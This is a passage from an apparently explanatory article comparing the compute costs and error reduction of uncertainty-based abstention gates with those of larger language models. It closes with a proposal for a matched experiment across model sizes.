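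In a hand-checked sample of 150 changed verdicts on answers, 64% had gone from right to wrong, so a changed verdict is not always a mistake. The study is good evidence that a filter needs testing with the model it will be used with, but it does not show how a larger model changes the number of false answers that reach users.

### What each answer costs

An instruction to abstain adds only a few words to the prompt, while the gate in Hintsanen's study needs several extra answers to each question. The paper reports that the gate and instruction together take 22 calls to the model, from the formula 6K + 4 with K = 3 samples. But it lists only 7 calls: three samples, two tests with rephrased questions, one gated answer and one instructed answer. Even at 7 calls, the combination uses seven times as many as the instruction alone, and it reduced GPT-3.5-turbo's wrong answers only from three to two.

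If all calls are about the same length, 7 calls to a small model are cheaper than one call to a large model only if the large model costs more than 7 times as much per call. For 22 calls, the threshold is 22 times. Hintsanen considers the expense justified in fields such as medicine, law and finance but not for casual conversation.

Sampling a small model repeatedly can take more computation than running a larger model once. For a dense model, the computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so ten samples from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model take about twice as much computation as one answer of the same length from the 14-billion-parameter model. On TriviaQA, the small model with repeated sampling had about the same error rate as the larger model and half the coverage. The small model still needs less memory, which may be the deciding factor on a phone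 or a cheap server.

Seifi and colleagues count the cost of a gate in passes through the model. P(True), in which the model judges its own answer, takes two passes including the answer itself. Kernel language entropy takes 11. Multiplying the passes by the number of parameters in billions gives a rough measure of computation for the Qwen2-VL family:

| Model | Gate | Relative computation | Coverage with at most 20% of answers wrong |
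|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | P(True) | 4 | 19% |
| 2B | Kernel language entropy | 22 | 25% |
| 7B | P(True) | 14 | 46% |
| 7B | Kernel language entropy | 77 | 48% |
| 72B | P(True) | 144 | 64% |
| 72B | Kernel language entropy | 792 | 65% |

In this family, using extra computation for a larger model usually worked better than using it for more samples. The 7-billion-parameter model with the low-compute gate used less computation than the 2-billion-parameter model with the high-compute gate and answered almost twice as many questions. Across the four families in the study, the average AUROC of P(True) also rose with model size, from 0.66 in the smallest models to 0.75 in the largest, while that of kernel language entropy hardly changed. A large model may therefore need only a low-compute gate.

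The measure is approximate. It overstates the compute P(True) uses, because judging an answer takes fewer tokens than writing one, and it omits the compute used by the separate model that compares the meanings of the samples. It is also more accurate for dense models than for mixtures of experts.

More samples do not always make a gate better. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that raising the number of samples from 5 to 20 did not improve error detection on TriviaQA, because confident errors recur in every sample. Taking two samples from each of five models worked better than taking ten from one. However, the system has to keep all five models in memory or load them one after another.

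Extra samples can be more useful when the system is searching for an acceptable answer. In *SAFER* (2025), raising the sampling limit from 1 to 19 lowered Qwen2.5 7B's abstention rate from 37% to 22% on CoQA, a set of questions asked in conversation. The gains had mostly leveled off by then, and the 14-billion-parameter model abstained less at every sampling limit.

### The experiment that is missing

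No published study appears to have compared the effects of model size and a guardrail under fully matched conditions. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* used one model family and one guardrail, but it matched the error limit instead of coverage and graded answers leniently. Zhang and colleagues matched coverage, but they tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and left larger ones to future work.

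A fair test would train one architecture at four or five sizes on the same text, with the same post-training. All the models would answer the same questions, mostly answerable ones, with common and rare facts in known proportions. A smaller, separate set of unanswerable questions would show whether each model abstained for the right reason. People would check a sample of the automated judge's labels at each model size, since it might make different mistakes on short, hesitant answers than on long, fluent ones.

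The researchers would then apply the same type of gate to every model, fitting the threshold and any probe separately for each. They would compare error rates at several levels of coverage, such as 90%, 70% and 50%. A model without a gate answers everything, so they would also need a baseline that withholds answers at random. Any improvement over that baseline at the same coverage comes from how the gate chooses which answers to withhold.

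Such a test would need many more than the 50 questions in Hintsanen's study. If the two systems' answers are independent, reliably distinguishing an 8% error rate from a 10% one takes about 3,200 released answers from each system, which requires about 6,400 questions at 50% coverage. Using the same questions for both systems could reduce that number.

Researchers could then use the formula from Zhang and colleagues, with the smallest ungated model as the baseline, to measure how much of the gain comes from better answers and how much from better-chosen abstentions. Repeating this at each model size and level of coverage, and recording the computation used, would show when a developer gains more from a larger model than from a better gate.
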